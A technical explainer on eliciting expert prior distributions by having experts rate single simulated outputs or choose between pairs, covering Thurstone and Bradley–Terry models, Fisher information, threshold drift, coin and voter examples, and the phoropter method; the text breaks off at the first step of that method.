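# Rating one simulation or choosing between two: how to ask experts whether simulated outputs are realistic

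## Why experts judge simulated outputs, and the two ways of asking

A computer simulation is a program that imitates a process, such as the spread of a disease or the way voters divide among political parties. Before the program runs, someone has to set at least one number that affects the output. This number is called a parameter and is usually written θ (the Greek letter theta). Each run produces an output, which may be a chart, an image, a clip or a data set. Most simulations involve chance, so two runs with the same θ give different outputs, and two different values of θ can give the same output.

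Often nobody knows the right value of θ and there are few data from which to estimate it, but there is a person who knows the process well. Prior elicitation is the practice of turning that expert's knowledge into a probability distribution over θ before new data come in. This belief distribution puts high probability on the values that fit what the expert thinks and low probability on the rest. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts from such a distribution, p(θ), and revises it once data arrive:

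p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × p(data | θ)

The second factor dominates when there is plenty of data, and the expert's contribution hardly matters. With few data, the conclusions depend mostly on p(θ), as Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) point out in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*. One of their examples is a company that wants to know how likely its new security system is to fail. No break-in has happened yet, so the decision depends almost entirely on the belief distribution.

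A coin-tossing example shows all the parts. Thomas, Pesonen and Corander (2020), in *Probabilistic Elicitation of Expert Knowledge Through Assessment of Computer Simulations*, use a simulation that tosses a coin 100 times. The parameter is the coin's bias q, the probability of heads on each toss. The output is the result of the 100 tosses, and the expert believes that the coin is fair (q = 0.5). Even in this simple case, an output does not reveal the parameter. A coin with q = 0.6 lands heads 55 times or fewer in about 18% of runs, and 55 heads would not surprise someone who believed the coin was fair.

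### Asking about the parameter or showing the output

The most common way to elicit a belief distribution is to ask about the parameter directly. For a drug that may cause blood clots, Falconer and colleagues suggest asking for the probability that the proportion of affected patients is 0.3 or less, or for the median, the value that the true proportion is equally likely to be above or below. Bockting (2026), in *Simulation-based expert prior elicitation*, reviews which of these questions people answer reasonably well. Medians and quartiles are standard. Means are a poor choice because people misjudge them when a distribution is lopsided, and variances are hard for experts to interpret. Questions about the 1st or 99th percentile run into overconfidence, which also affects less extreme percentiles. Falconer and colleagues cite work in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained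 the true value. After collecting a few such answers, the analyst usually chooses a family of distributions and uses least squares to find the member whose cumulative probabilities lie closest to them, as Pitcan (2026) describes in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*.

All this assumes that the expert has a view about θ. Sometimes that is reasonable, since the mass of a star means something to an astronomer whatever statistical model is in use. But Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2024) note in *Prior Knowledge Elicitation* that in the social sciences a parameter often has meaning only inside its own model, and that a neural network can have thousands of parameters with no interpretation. Thomas and colleagues worked with a parameter that is hard to interpret in this way. Their second simulation sorts 100 voters into parties, and a number α between 0 and 1 controls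 how widely the voters scatter. A Norwegian voter can't be expected to have an opinion about the median of α, but can look at a chart in which 100 people support fifteen parties, with most people backing the largest two, and judge whether it looks like Norway.

A separate obstacle is that most people, according to Mikkola and colleagues, cannot put what they know into probabilities, although they will supply numbers when asked, perhaps after very little thought. Experts can judge an output without giving any probabilities. Pitcan adds that summaries such as quantiles become harder to communicate as the number of parameters grows, while concrete examples stay natural. In Pitcan's own method, however, the expert supplies the examples instead of judging simulated ones.

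Showing outputs moves the hard work from the expert to the analyst, who must infer a distribution over θ from opinions about outputs. Bockting explains that answers about outcomes generally cannot determine a single belief distribution, because the analyst cannot separate the expert's uncertainty about the parameter from random variation in the outcomes. For example, two experts could both find anything from 35 to 65 heads believable, one because they are certain that q = 0.5 but allow generously for luck, the other because they are unsure whether q is 0.45 or 0.55 and allow less for luck. Bockting also sees no reason to avoid direct questions when an expert does know something about the parameter, for instance from a meta-analysis. The case for showing outputs is therefore strongest where θ has no everyday meaning but the outputs do.

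Either way the work goes through four stages, which Bockting takes from a 2005 review by Garthwaite and colleagues:

1. **Setup.** The analyst defines the problem, chooses one or more experts and decides what to ask them about. When the experts are to judge outputs, this includes deciding what an output will look like on the screen: a bare count of heads, say, or the full sequence of tosses.
2. **Elicitation.** The expert answers the questions, often with the help of a facilitator who explains the task.
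3. **Fitting.** The analyst turns the answers into a belief distribution. Thomas and colleagues do this with a method called PRECIOUS, which trains a statistical classifier on the expert's answers.
4. **Assessment.** The analyst shows the expert what the fitted distribution implies. If the expert does not recognise it as a fair account of what they think, both go back to an earlier stage.

### The rating and the choice

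In a realism rating, the expert looks at one output alone and judges its realism, or verisimilitude, which is how much it looks like something reality could have produced. The answer can be yes or no, or a position on a scale. For the coin, a typical question would be "Could these 100 tosses have come from the real coin?"

In a pairwise choice, the expert looks at two outputs, normally from two different parameter values, and picks the more realistic one. For the coin, a typical question is "Which of these two sets of 100 tosses looks more like the real coin?" Like the rating question, it does not mention q.

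For their coin demonstration, Thomas and colleagues replaced the human expert with an automated one that follows a fixed rule. In the rating task, it rejects any output with fewer than 35 or more than 65 heads and accepts everything else. In the choice task, it picks the output whose number of heads is closer to 50. A fair coin produces between 35 and 65 heads in about 998 runs out of 1,000, so the rating rule very rarely rejects a real output from a fair coin.

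The wording needs more care with human experts. Thomas and colleagues asked their Norwegian participants whether a chart accurately represented the party membership of 100 voters drawn at random from a randomly chosen neighbourhood in the country. They also reminded participants that a sample of 100 is noisy and that neighbourhoods differ. Without the reminder, participants might well compare each chart with the national election result, reject any that differed from it, and so seem far more certain about α than they are.

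Experts can also compare a simulated output with a real one to test a finished simulation. In *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), attorneys compared testimony from a simulated witness with authentic testimony, without knowing which was which, and showed no systematic preference for either. This use of pairs is easy to confuse with elicitation, where both outputs are simulated and the analyst wants to learn which parameter values the expert finds believable.

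### Scores, thresholds and noise

Unlike the automated expert, people sometimes give different answers to the same question. The standard explanation comes from Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two things several times will sometimes reverse the verdict. Thurstone had in mind lifted weights, shades of grey, handwriting specimens and children's drawings. He proposed that each specimen evokes an impression somewhere on an inner scale, and that this impression fluctuates around a most common value.

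For simulated outputs, the most common value is the output's realism score, u. Nobody observes u directly, and the expert perceives it with noise that has standard deviation σ. To give a yes-or-no rating, the expert also needs an acceptance threshold, c, and calls an output realistic when its perceived score is above c.

For the coin, let u be the distance between the number of heads and 50, with a minus sign in front. Fifty heads then scores 0, and the limits of 35 and 65 heads put the threshold at −15. Here are three outputs on that scale, with the threshold drawn as a vertical bar:

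```
        less realistic             more realistic

        C---------|-----B-------------------A---+
u      -20       -15   -12                 -2   0
heads   70        65    62                  48  50
```

Suppose that the expert's noise has a standard deviation of 5 on this scale. The chance of a "realistic" verdict is

P(realistic) = Φ((u − c) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Output A, with 48 heads, is so far above the threshold that the expert accepts it more than 99% of the time. Output B, with 62 heads, clears the threshold by only 3 points and gets a yes about 73% of the time. Shown B on two separate occasions, this expert would give two different answers about 40% of the time. Output C lies below the threshold and still gets a yes in 16% of showings.

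A pairwise choice involves no threshold. The expert has two noisy impressions and picks the higher. In the simplest version of Thurstone's law, Case V, the noise is equally large for both outputs and the two impressions fluctuate independently, which gives

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / (√2 σ))

The √2 appears because the difference between two independent impressions has twice the variance of one. With σ = 5, the expert picks A over B about 92% of the time and B over C about 87%. Thurstone used the formula in reverse, to infer unobserved scores from observed choices. If an expert prefers one output to another in 76 of 100 showings, their scores differ by about one σ.

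The assumption that most needs checking is independence, which Thurstone thought could fail in two ways. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, so the fluctuations move together and partly cancel when the observer compares the two. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the noise in the difference from 1.41σ to σ. Contrast has the opposite effect, because a very fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the noise to 1.73σ. Thurstone thought it safe to assume zero correlation for complex material such as handwriting, where contrast is slight. Simulated charts are probably more like handwriting than lifted weights, but this is a guess until someone measures the correlation for the outputs in question.

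The other standard formula dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item a positive "worth" π and set

P(A chosen over B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

An output with three times the worth of its rival wins 75% of the time. Taking u as the logarithm of π turns this into a formula about score differences, like Thurstone's:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

Agresti (1992) uses an equivalent form, in which the logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals the difference between the two scores. The idea predates 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with what seems to be the first version, a 1929 method for chess competition.

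The choice of formula makes little practical difference. Bradley reports that the two give very similar results. If the units are set so that a certain score difference gives a 75% preference under both, doubling the difference gives 90% under Bradley–Terry and 91% under Thurstone, and tripling it gives 96% and 98%. An analyst would need a great many answers about pairs in which one output is strongly preferred to tell the two formulas apart.

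More importantly, both formulas give each output a single score, as if realism were one quantity. An output can look right in one respect and wrong in another, and then the expert's verdict may depend on which output it is compared with. Bradley found that the 1952 model usually fitted data from food and consumer tests well, and that when it failed, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. For the coin, that item might be an output with a perfect count of exactly 50 heads that no one would believe, because all of them come in the first 50 tosses.

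### Four questions for the user

The choice between the two formats depends first on what their answers reveal about θ. In the formulas, a rating depends on the distance between an output's score and the threshold, while a choice depends only on the distance between two scores. Adding ten points to every score would therefore change the ratings but not the choices.

Under Case V, a choice is noisier than a rating (√2σ compared with σ). But Case V also assumes a fixed threshold, and a real expert's threshold may drift during a session.

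The two ways of asking may also demand different amounts of effort from the expert. Bradley, whose interest in pairs came from sensory testing, held that judging is easier when people consider few samples at a time. Rating involves only one output at a time, but deciding whether it is realistic enough may take more thought than picking the better of a pair. Response time is an imperfect measure of this effort because, as Mikkola and colleagues warn, a tired expert may answer quickly but carelessly.

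Mikkola and colleagues list criteria, taken from earlier work by Johnson and colleagues, for checking the belief distribution that either format produces: whether it captures what the expert believes, whether a second session would reproduce it, and whether it would change if the expert's beliefs changed. They regard the first as perhaps the hardest to assess, because an expert's opinion of the finished distribution can suffer from the same biases as the answers that went into it. One remedy they propose is to train participants on data from a model whose settings the analyst already knows, then see whether the elicitation recovers those settings.

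## What a rating and a choice each reveal about the parameter

The formulas for ratings and choices have so far described single outputs. To learn about θ, the analyst needs a score for each parameter value. Let u(θ) be the average realism score of the outputs that the simulation produces at θ. An answer about one output is then a noisy answer about u(θ), and the noise has two sources: the expert's impression fluctuates, and the simulation gives a different output on every run. If σ covers both sources, the two formats fit into one model:

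P(yes) = Φ((u(θ) − c) / σ)

P(θ₁ chosen over θ₂) = Φ((u(θ₁) − u(θ₂)) / (√2 σ))

The first line comes from signal detection theory, which studies how observers decide whether they saw or heard something. The threshold is called the criterion in that field, as in *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making*. The second line is Thurstone's. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, combine the two to pick the best few of many candidates, such as job applicants. They treat a thumbs-up rating as a comparison with an invisible extra item whose score is the threshold. A rating is thus also a comparison, made against the expert's own idea of "realistic enough".

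### What the answers leave open

On the coin scale used earlier, the score is minus the distance from 50 heads, the threshold is −15 and σ is 5. Outputs with 48 and 38 heads score −2 and −12. The expert accepts the first 99.5% of the time and the second 73% of the time. Outputs with 20 and 10 heads score −30 and −40, and the expert almost never accepts either. The scores in each pair differ by 10 points, so the expert picks the better output 92% of the time in both pairs. An analyst who saw only these choices could not tell which pair the expert considers more realistic.

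This holds for every model in which choices depend only on score differences. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, deal with this by requiring the scores to add up to zero, which is a convention and not a finding about quality. The same limitation applies when chatbots are trained with a "reward model", which learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such training does not show whether a response is good in absolute terms, only whether it should score above another response to the same prompt.

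Ratings show how far each parameter value is above or below the threshold for "realistic", because they determine u(θ) − c. But they don't distinguish a bad simulation from a strict expert, since lowering every score by ten points has the same effect as raising the threshold by ten. In Thomas and colleagues' voter study, some participants rejected all but a few of the charts, and their ratings gave nearly flat curves over α. Perhaps no value of α produces realistic elections, or perhaps these participants had high standards. The choices gave an informative curve for every participant, and Thomas and colleagues note that misspecification matters less in this format. This helps in finding the best α, but an informative curve from choices is not evidence that the simulation is realistic.

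Real outputs can help in both formats. If an expert rejects real charts that the analyst has mixed in with the simulated ones, the threshold is too strict. In a choice task, a real chart can serve as a fixed reference. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019) say in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* that an experimenter needs such a reference to attach absolute values to choices. They add that errors accumulate as items get further from the reference, so with a real chart as the reference, scores are more precise for nearly realistic outputs than for very unrealistic ones.

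Adding a constant to u(θ) does not move its peak, so choices can still locate the most realistic parameter value. Goldberger and Rudi had to stop an early version of their algorithm from using its budget on ratings that only revealed the average quality of all the items, which is useless for choosing the best ones. Someone who already trusts the simulation likewise doesn't need to know how realistic its outputs are overall, but that information is needed to decide whether to use the simulation at all, and choices do not provide it.

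Jourdan and Flammarion (2026) prove in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* that neither format always reveals more about the parameter. Their judge rates a sample as good if its probability density under the true distribution is above a cutoff, and prefers whichever of two samples has the higher density. If the true distribution is a bell curve with an unknown centre and the cutoff is higher than the top of the curve, the judge rejects every sample, so the ratings give no information about the centre. Each choice still shows which side of the midpoint between the two samples the centre is on.

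The reverse happens with waiting times that follow an exponential distribution, where a shorter wait always has a higher density than a longer one. The judge prefers the shorter of two waits whatever the true rate is, so the choices say nothing about the rate. The ratings do, because the longest wait that the judge accepts depends on the rate. (Two rates can share the same longest wait. Jourdan and Flammarion decide between them by looking at the samples, which come from the true distribution. An analyst who picks the parameter values for an elicitation does not have that help.)

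Jourdan and Flammarion also show how to use ratings when the threshold is unknown. Every output the judge accepted must score higher than every output the judge rejected, so each such pair implies a choice that can be used without knowing the threshold. With a human expert, this works only to the extent that the threshold stays the same and the expert makes no mistakes.

Both formats also leave the unit of the scale undetermined. Doubling all the scores, the threshold and σ leaves every probability unchanged, so the analyst has to fix one of them by assumption. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that two thresholds at known positions remove this ambiguity for ratings. Suppose an expert judges whether an output is "possible", with a threshold at −15, and whether it is "convincing", with a threshold at −5. If the expert answers yes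 84% of the time to the first question and 16% to the second, the thresholds lie one standard deviation below and one above the output's score, so the score is −10 and σ is 5. The known thresholds supply the unit and the zero point, which the answers alone cannot determine.

### How much one answer tells

Fisher information measures how much an answer tells about a score. It compares how quickly the probability P of a yes changes with the score to how unpredictable the answer is:

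I = (dP/du)² / (P(1 − P))

With n answers, the variance of a good estimate is roughly 1/(nI). For a rating, the slope dP/du is steepest at the threshold, where it equals 0.399/σ and P is one half. This gives

I = 0.399² / (0.25 σ²) ≈ 0.64/σ²

A choice gives information about the difference between two scores, with √2σ in place of σ. This information is greatest when the two scores are equal, at about 0.32/σ².

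The formats can be compared fairly by how precisely each measures that difference. A rating at the threshold measures one output's score with a variance of σ²/0.64, or 1.57σ², so the difference between two such scores has a variance of twice that, 3.14σ². One choice measures the difference with a variance of σ²/0.32, which is also 3.14σ². One choice therefore gives as much information about the difference as two ratings, one of each output. The two ratings also show where the pair lies relative to the threshold.

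Routh, Paramasivam and colleagues (2023), in *Rating and ranking preparedness characteristics important for veterinary workplace clinical training*, call choices efficient because each answer gives information about two items, while a rating gives information about only one. That is true, but a choice gives information only about the gap between the two items' scores. If the analyst already knew B's score exactly, a choice between A and B would give at most half as much information about A as a rating against a known threshold.

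These are best cases, and the information falls off as the distance grows:

| Distance, in units of σ | Rating: distance from the threshold | Choice: distance between the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64/σ² | 0.32/σ² |
| 1 | 0.44/σ² | 0.26/σ² |
| 2 | 0.13/σ² | 0.15/σ² |
| 3 | 0.01/σ² | 0.05/σ² |

Choices have the greatest advantage over ratings when two outputs are close to each other but far from the threshold. If both outputs lie 3σ above it, the expert accepts both nearly every time, and one choice between them gives more than 40 times as much information about their difference as one rating of each.

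The calculation assumes that σ is the same in both formats. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues estimated that ratings were 1.24 times as noisy as choices for still images and 1.5 times as noisy for compressed video. If yes-or-no ratings were noisier by the same factors, one choice would be worth about 3.1 ratings for images and 4.5 for video. These figures are only a rough guide, because the participants rated on a scale and the noise estimates include disagreement between people. Shah and colleagues found that, apart from constants, the error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as answers accumulate, so the comparison depends on ratios like these.

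Information about θ equals information about u(θ) multiplied by the square of the slope of u(θ), so a high value for the second does not guarantee a high value for the first. Near the most realistic value, a smooth score curve is almost flat, so ratings there give little information about exactly where the peak is. Ratings are most informative on the flanks, where the expert's verdict is about to change from yes to no, and give little information far out, where it is always no. A choice is least informative about θ when the two values are nearly the same or when one is obviously better. The most useful pairs have two well-separated values on opposite sides of the peak that look about equally realistic, because a small shift of the peak in either direction would then change the expert's choice.

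### A threshold that moves

Experiments on perception suggest that the threshold, treated so far as a fixed number, varies from one trial to the next. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* describes notable variation of this kind in the criterion, and notes that ignoring it biases estimates of an observer's sensitivity and threshold.

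If the threshold varies around c with standard deviation τ, independently of everything else, the rating formula becomes

P(yes) = Φ((u(θ) − c) / √(σ² + τ²))

The choice formula doesn't change, because it contains no threshold. Goldberger and Rudi likewise include uncertainty about the threshold only in the noise of ratings. With τ = σ, the best rating gives 0.32/σ² instead of 0.64/σ², and one choice is worth four ratings. On the coin scale, the expert would accept an output with 62 heads 66% of the time instead of 73%, and one with 70 heads 24% of the time instead of 16%. The acceptance curve over θ becomes shallower, and an analyst who didn't know about the drift would attribute this to noisy perception.

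Slow drift in an expert's strictness is more harmful than random jitter. An expert who gets stricter over an hour will accept more of the early outputs than of the late ones, so if the analyst showed low values of θ first, those values will look more realistic than they are. Showing the outputs in random order turns this bias into noise. Experts also differ in strictness, and pooling their ratings under a single threshold adds those differences to τ. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that when a judge chooses between two outputs, the judge's general leniency applies to both and cancels out.

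Choices have a similar but smaller problem, since an expert may favour the output on the left. *Relating Approach-to-Target and Detection Tasks in Animal Psychoacoustics* notes that any forced choice allows such a bias, but that a left-or-right decision probably needs less adjustment from trial to trial than a yes-or-no decision. The resulting difference was subtle in its data. Randomly swapping the sides stops this bias from favouring any parameter value.

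### The coin, worked exactly

For the automated coin expert of Thomas and colleagues, both probabilities follow from the binomial distribution, without assuming a bell curve. When rating, the expert accepts an output with 35 to 65 heads in 100 tosses. When choosing, it prefers the output with the count nearer 50. These rules are fixed, so all the randomness comes from the tosses. The table gives the chance that the expert accepts an output from a coin with bias q, and the chance that it prefers an output from a fair coin to one from that coin, with ties split evenly. By symmetry, q = 0.4 gives the same figures as q = 0.6. The columns for 1,000 tosses scale the rules in proportion, so the expert accepts 350 to 650 heads.

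| q | Accepted, 100 tosses | Accepted, 1,000 tosses | Fair coin wins, 100 tosses | Fair coin wins, 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 98.3% | over 99.9% | 63.5% | 97.5% |
| 0.60 | 87.0% | over 99.9% | 85.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.65 | 53.8% | 51.2% | 96.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.70 | 16.3% | under 0.1% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

With 100 tosses, acceptance barely changes between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, then drops steeply and is close to zero from about 0.75. Ratings can therefore show that q is somewhere in the middle but can hardly distinguish 0.5 from 0.53. Choices are more informative in this range, because the expert already picks the fair coin noticeably more often than a coin with q = 0.55. They also remain informative when the expert would reject almost every output. The expert rejects outputs from coins with q = 0.8 and q = 0.9 more than 99.9%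 of the time, but when choosing between the two, it picks the 0.8 coin about 98% of the time.

Multiplying a uniform distribution by the acceptance probability and rescaling the result to total 1 turns the ratings into a curve over q. For the choices, Thomas and colleagues set the odds of a choice equal to the ratio of the expert's belief in the two parameter values, comparing each value with the most believable one. At q = 0.55 the odds are 36.5 to 63.5, so the curve is 0.57 times as high there as at 0.5. It is 0.17 times as high at 0.6 and 0.004 times as high at 0.7.

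Both curves correctly peak at 0.5. The rating curve has a broad top and a standard deviation of 0.10, while the choice curve is more pointed, with a standard deviation of about 0.057. When Thomas and colleagues ran their procedure on this expert, the curve from ratings also had more distinct shoulders. The shoulders come from the limits of 35 and 65 heads, which are blurred by the randomness of the tosses.

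### Where the width comes from

With 1,000 tosses, the standard deviation of the choice curve falls to about 0.018, less than a third of what it was. The expert follows the same rule and has learned nothing new about the coin. The curve narrows because the proportion of heads varies less over a longer run, so the expert picks the fairer coin more reliably. An analyst who took the curve's width for the expert's uncertainty would wrongly conclude that the expert had become three times as sure.

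The rating curve hardly narrows, with its standard deviation falling from 0.10 to 0.088. Its edges get steeper, but the acceptance rule keeps them near 0.35 and 0.65. A stricter expert who accepted only 45 to 55 heads in 100 would be no more certain about q and would make exactly the same choices as the lenient one, but their rating curve would have a standard deviation of 0.058, about the same as the choice curve's.

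Even the stability of the rating curve depends on how the expert understands the question. The limits of 35 and 65 heads in 100 tosses lie three standard deviations either side of the average for a fair coin. An expert who asked each time whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the result would use limits of about 453 and 547 heads for 1,000 tosses, and the curve would narrow to a standard deviation of about 0.03. An expert with a fixed tolerance for odd-looking proportions would use 350 and 650. The analyst could find out which rule the expert is using by showing outputs of both lengths, but not from answers about one length alone.

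So the width of a belief distribution depends on the threshold if it comes from ratings, and on the assumed amount of noise if it comes from choices. The width doesn't necessarily measure how unsure the expert is. For example, the automated expert's true belief distribution is a single spike at q = 0.5.

Perfectly consistent choices show the order in which an expert ranks values of q, but not how much more believable one value is than another. This remains a problem even if the analyst removes the randomness of the simulation, which is known exactly, by relating the choices to the number of heads instead of to q. The expert always prefers the count nearer 50, so the curve collapses to a spike. That happens to be right for this expert, but someone who thought q could be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, with 0.5 the best guess, might well make the same choices every time.

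### When the odds of a choice equal a ratio of beliefs

Setting the odds equal to the ratio of beliefs is correct under one set of conditions. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that the score of a parameter value is the logarithm of the expert's belief density there, u(θ) = log p(θ), and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise scale s. The odds are then

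P(θ₁ chosen) / P(θ₂ chosen) = (p(θ₁) / p(θ₂))^(1/s)

The odds of choosing one value over another equal the ratio of their densities only if the noise level s is 1. If the belief distribution is a bell curve and the analyst wrongly assumes s = 1, the estimated standard deviation is √s times the true one. An expert with s = 4 looks twice as uncertain as they are, and one with s = 1/4 looks half as uncertain. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami therefore say that recovering the density exactly requires knowing both the family and the level of the noise. Their expert also compares parameter values directly. When an expert compares simulated outputs instead, the randomness of the simulation adds to the expert's own.

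The condition fails in the coin example. The expert's belief in q = 0.5 relative to q = 0.55 is a single number that does not depend on how many tosses the analyst shows. But the odds in favour of the fair coin are 1.7 to 1 with 100 tosses and about 39 to 1 with 1,000, so they cannot both equal the ratio of beliefs. In fact, neither does, because this expert is certain that the coin is fair.

The second test doesn't require knowing what the expert believes. Ratios of densities multiply, so if 0.5 is 6 times as believable as 0.6, and 0.6 is 13.6 times as believable as 0.7, then 0.5 must be about 82 times as believable as 0.7. With 100 tosses, the coin expert's choices give odds of 6 to 1 and 13.6 to 1 for the two shorter steps, but about 280 to 1 for the direct comparison of 0.5 and 0.7. An analyst who multiplied the odds for the two shorter steps would get a belief ratio less than a third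 as large as the direct comparison gives.

Thurstone's formula produces this failure in general, not just for coins. Two equal steps with odds of 5.3 to 1 would combine to 28 to 1 if odds multiplied, but the formula gives 43 to 1. Only the Bradley–Terry formula makes odds multiply for every set of values. The two formulas differ most for lopsided pairs, which determine the tails of the belief distribution. Passing the test would not settle the matter, because odds multiply under Bradley–Terry for every value of s.

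The same caution applies to the human results. When Thomas and colleagues averaged their participants' distributions over α, the ratings gave standard deviations of 0.26 for the United States and 0.25 for Norway, and the choices gave 0.21 and 0.20. A flat distribution between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29. The average α was higher for Norway in both formats, which agrees with its larger number of parties, and comparing averages depends less on the noise and the threshold than comparing widths does. The curves from choices may be narrower because participants conveyed more in that format, because strict thresholds flattened the ratings, or because the odds of a choice were treated as a ratio of beliefs. The standard deviations alone cannot separate these explanations.

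## Choosing the answer options: yes or no, scales, choices and mixtures

A yes-or-no rating and a forced choice each give the expert two answers. Extra options can draw more information from the same outputs if the expert uses them consistently throughout the session. The table shows the most that extra options can achieve, again measured in Fisher information, when the boundaries between answers are well placed and never move.

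| Possible answers | Rating: information about one score | Choice: information about the difference between two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64/σ² | 0.32/σ² |
| 3 | 0.81/σ² | 0.40/σ² |
| 4 | 0.88/σ² | 0.44/σ² |
| 5 | 0.92/σ² | 0.46/σ² |
| No limit | 1/σ² | 0.5/σ² |

Adding a third answer option recovers about half of what the two-option version loses, and a fifth adds very little. The gains will be smaller with real experts, because they have to apply each extra boundary between answers consistently.

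### Rating on a scale

A yes-or-no question gives only 0.13/σ² of Fisher information about an output two standard deviations from its boundary. A five-point scale with boundaries one σ apart gives 0.64/σ² at the same distance from its middle. Scales are therefore most useful early in an elicitation, when the outputs range from convincing to clearly unrealistic and the analyst doesn't yet know which parameter values matter.

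However, the expert has to keep the four boundaries between grades consistent, and words such as "fair" and "good" mean different things to different people. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues say that raters need careful training for this reason. They add that an image rated 4 out of 5 in one experiment could get a 2 in another because the training or the range of images was different. Estimating each expert's boundaries from the answers is safer than assuming that the grades are equally spaced.

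Anchor examples, which show the expert what each grade looks like, can make ratings on a scale more consistent. They are easy to find in image-quality research, where the undistorted original can represent the top grade. They are risky in prior elicitation, because an analyst who shows a chart with 50 heads as an example of a realistic output is telling the expert that the coin is fair. The examples should be real outputs if these exist, or outputs from a different process that the expert also knows.

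"Anchor" can also mean an item with a known answer that the analyst mixes in to check the raters. *RFW-S* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such anchors. It describes a collection of simulated soft objects, such as sponges, towels and bags, with automatic checks on how each object behaves when it is dropped or squeezed. To help set the limits for these checks, ten experts each watched 19 short clips and rated them on five-point scales for settling, deformation, recovery, contact and overall plausibility. Of the 190 clips, 150 were ordinary and 40 were anchors. Half of the anchors showed objects deliberately made too soft.

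The checks had counted an object as failing to settle if it was still moving at more than 5% of its peak speed at the end of the clip. This happened in 38 of the test clips, but the experts judged the object settled in 37 of them, so Guo and colleagues stopped rejecting objects for this reason. However, the experts gave high marks for settling to 148 of all 150 test clips, and high marks for overall plausibility to 141, although the sample deliberately included clips that had failed the checks. Either the old limit was too strict or these experts would accept almost anything. Ratings of the softened anchors could help to decide which, if the anchors are reliable, but a manual review changed the labels of ten of the 40.

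Only one expert rated each clip, so a low rating could reflect a bad clip or a strict expert. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reliability would take several ratings per clip. With the same number of answers, two experts could have rated each of 95 clips.

### Forced choices, ties and strength

In a forced choice, experts don't have to decide where the boundary between realistic and unrealistic lies, so they need little training. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) describes such experiments as simple to run but harder to analyse than ratings. Experts will probably complain most about pairs that look equally realistic, because they must still choose one.

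A tie button removes this complaint. Suppose the expert presses it whenever the two impressions differ by less than a margin δ. On the coin scale, with σ = 5 and δ = 3 points, an expert who sees two equally realistic outputs calls a tie 33% of the time. If the scores differ by 10 points, this falls to 13%. If the expert applies the margin consistently, the button increases the information from a close pair by about a quarter.

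The analyst has to decide how to count ties. A common shortcut is to count each tie as half a vote for each output, which works if the margin is small. With a margin of δ = 3 points and a true difference of 10 points, it gives an estimate of 9.2 points. But a cautious expert with a margin of 10 points calls a tie in half of these showings, and the estimate drops to 4.7. Estimating δ along with the scores avoids this underestimate. Ties that an expert calls out of tiredness are harder to correct for, because they don't depend on the outputs.

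A tie also doesn't show whether the expert thought both outputs were good or both were bad. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "equally bad" would show this, and one study of hydrographs (charts of river flow) offered its experts an "equally bad" option.

Experts can also grade the strength of their preference, for example as "slightly more realistic" or "much more realistic". A single graded answer separates a near tie from an obvious win, whereas a forced choice shows the size of a difference only when the comparison is repeated. However, each expert has to decide how large a difference counts as "much". Differences in strictness cancel out in a plain choice, but they affect graded answers because some experts use the strong grades more readily than others.

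### Picking the best of several

The expert can also pick the most realistic of several outputs. Picking one out of five settles four of the ten pairwise comparisons, because the winner beats each of the others, but leaves the six comparisons among the rest undecided. The expert has to consider all five outputs at once, and the analyst doesn't learn whether the runner-up was close.

Casement and Kahle (2018), in *Graphical prior elicitation in univariate models*, based an elicitation method on this kind of answer. For a proportion such as the coin's bias, the expert sees five bar charts, each simulated with a different value of the parameter, and picks the most realistic. The computer then simulates five new charts using a narrower range of values. After several rounds, the range closes in on one value, which becomes the peak of the belief distribution.

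The expert's picks determine the peak of their belief distribution but not its width. To set the width, the expert has to say roughly how many observations their experience is worth. If the peak is at 0.5, an answer of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.05, and an answer of 25 gives 0.10. Few people have had reason to think about this single number, but it determines how much weight the expert's opinion carries against new data.

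### The phoropter method

*The phoropter method* (Casement and Kahle, 2022) replaced that question with graded choices. A phoropter is the instrument opticians use to switch lenses while asking "one or two?". The method is based on the Metropolis algorithm, a standard way of drawing values from a probability distribution by comparing only two values at a time.

The algorithm takes a random walk through the possible values. At each step it proposes a value near the current one. If the proposed value is at least as probable, the walk moves there. If it is less probable, the walk moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stays where it is and counts the current value again:

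P(move) = min(1, p(θ proposed) / p(θ current))

In the long run, the share of steps the walk spends at each value matches that value's probability. Suppose there are only two values, and one is three times as probable as the other. The walk makes every proposed move to the more probable value, but only one in three proposed moves back. The numbers of moves in the two directions balance when the walk spends three times as many steps at the more probable value.

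Normally a computer calculates the ratio. In the phoropter method, the expert supplies it by comparing two charts:

1. **Starting value.** The expert gives a typical result, such as 67 successes in 100 trials, and the walk starts at 0.67. The answer doesn't have to be accurate.
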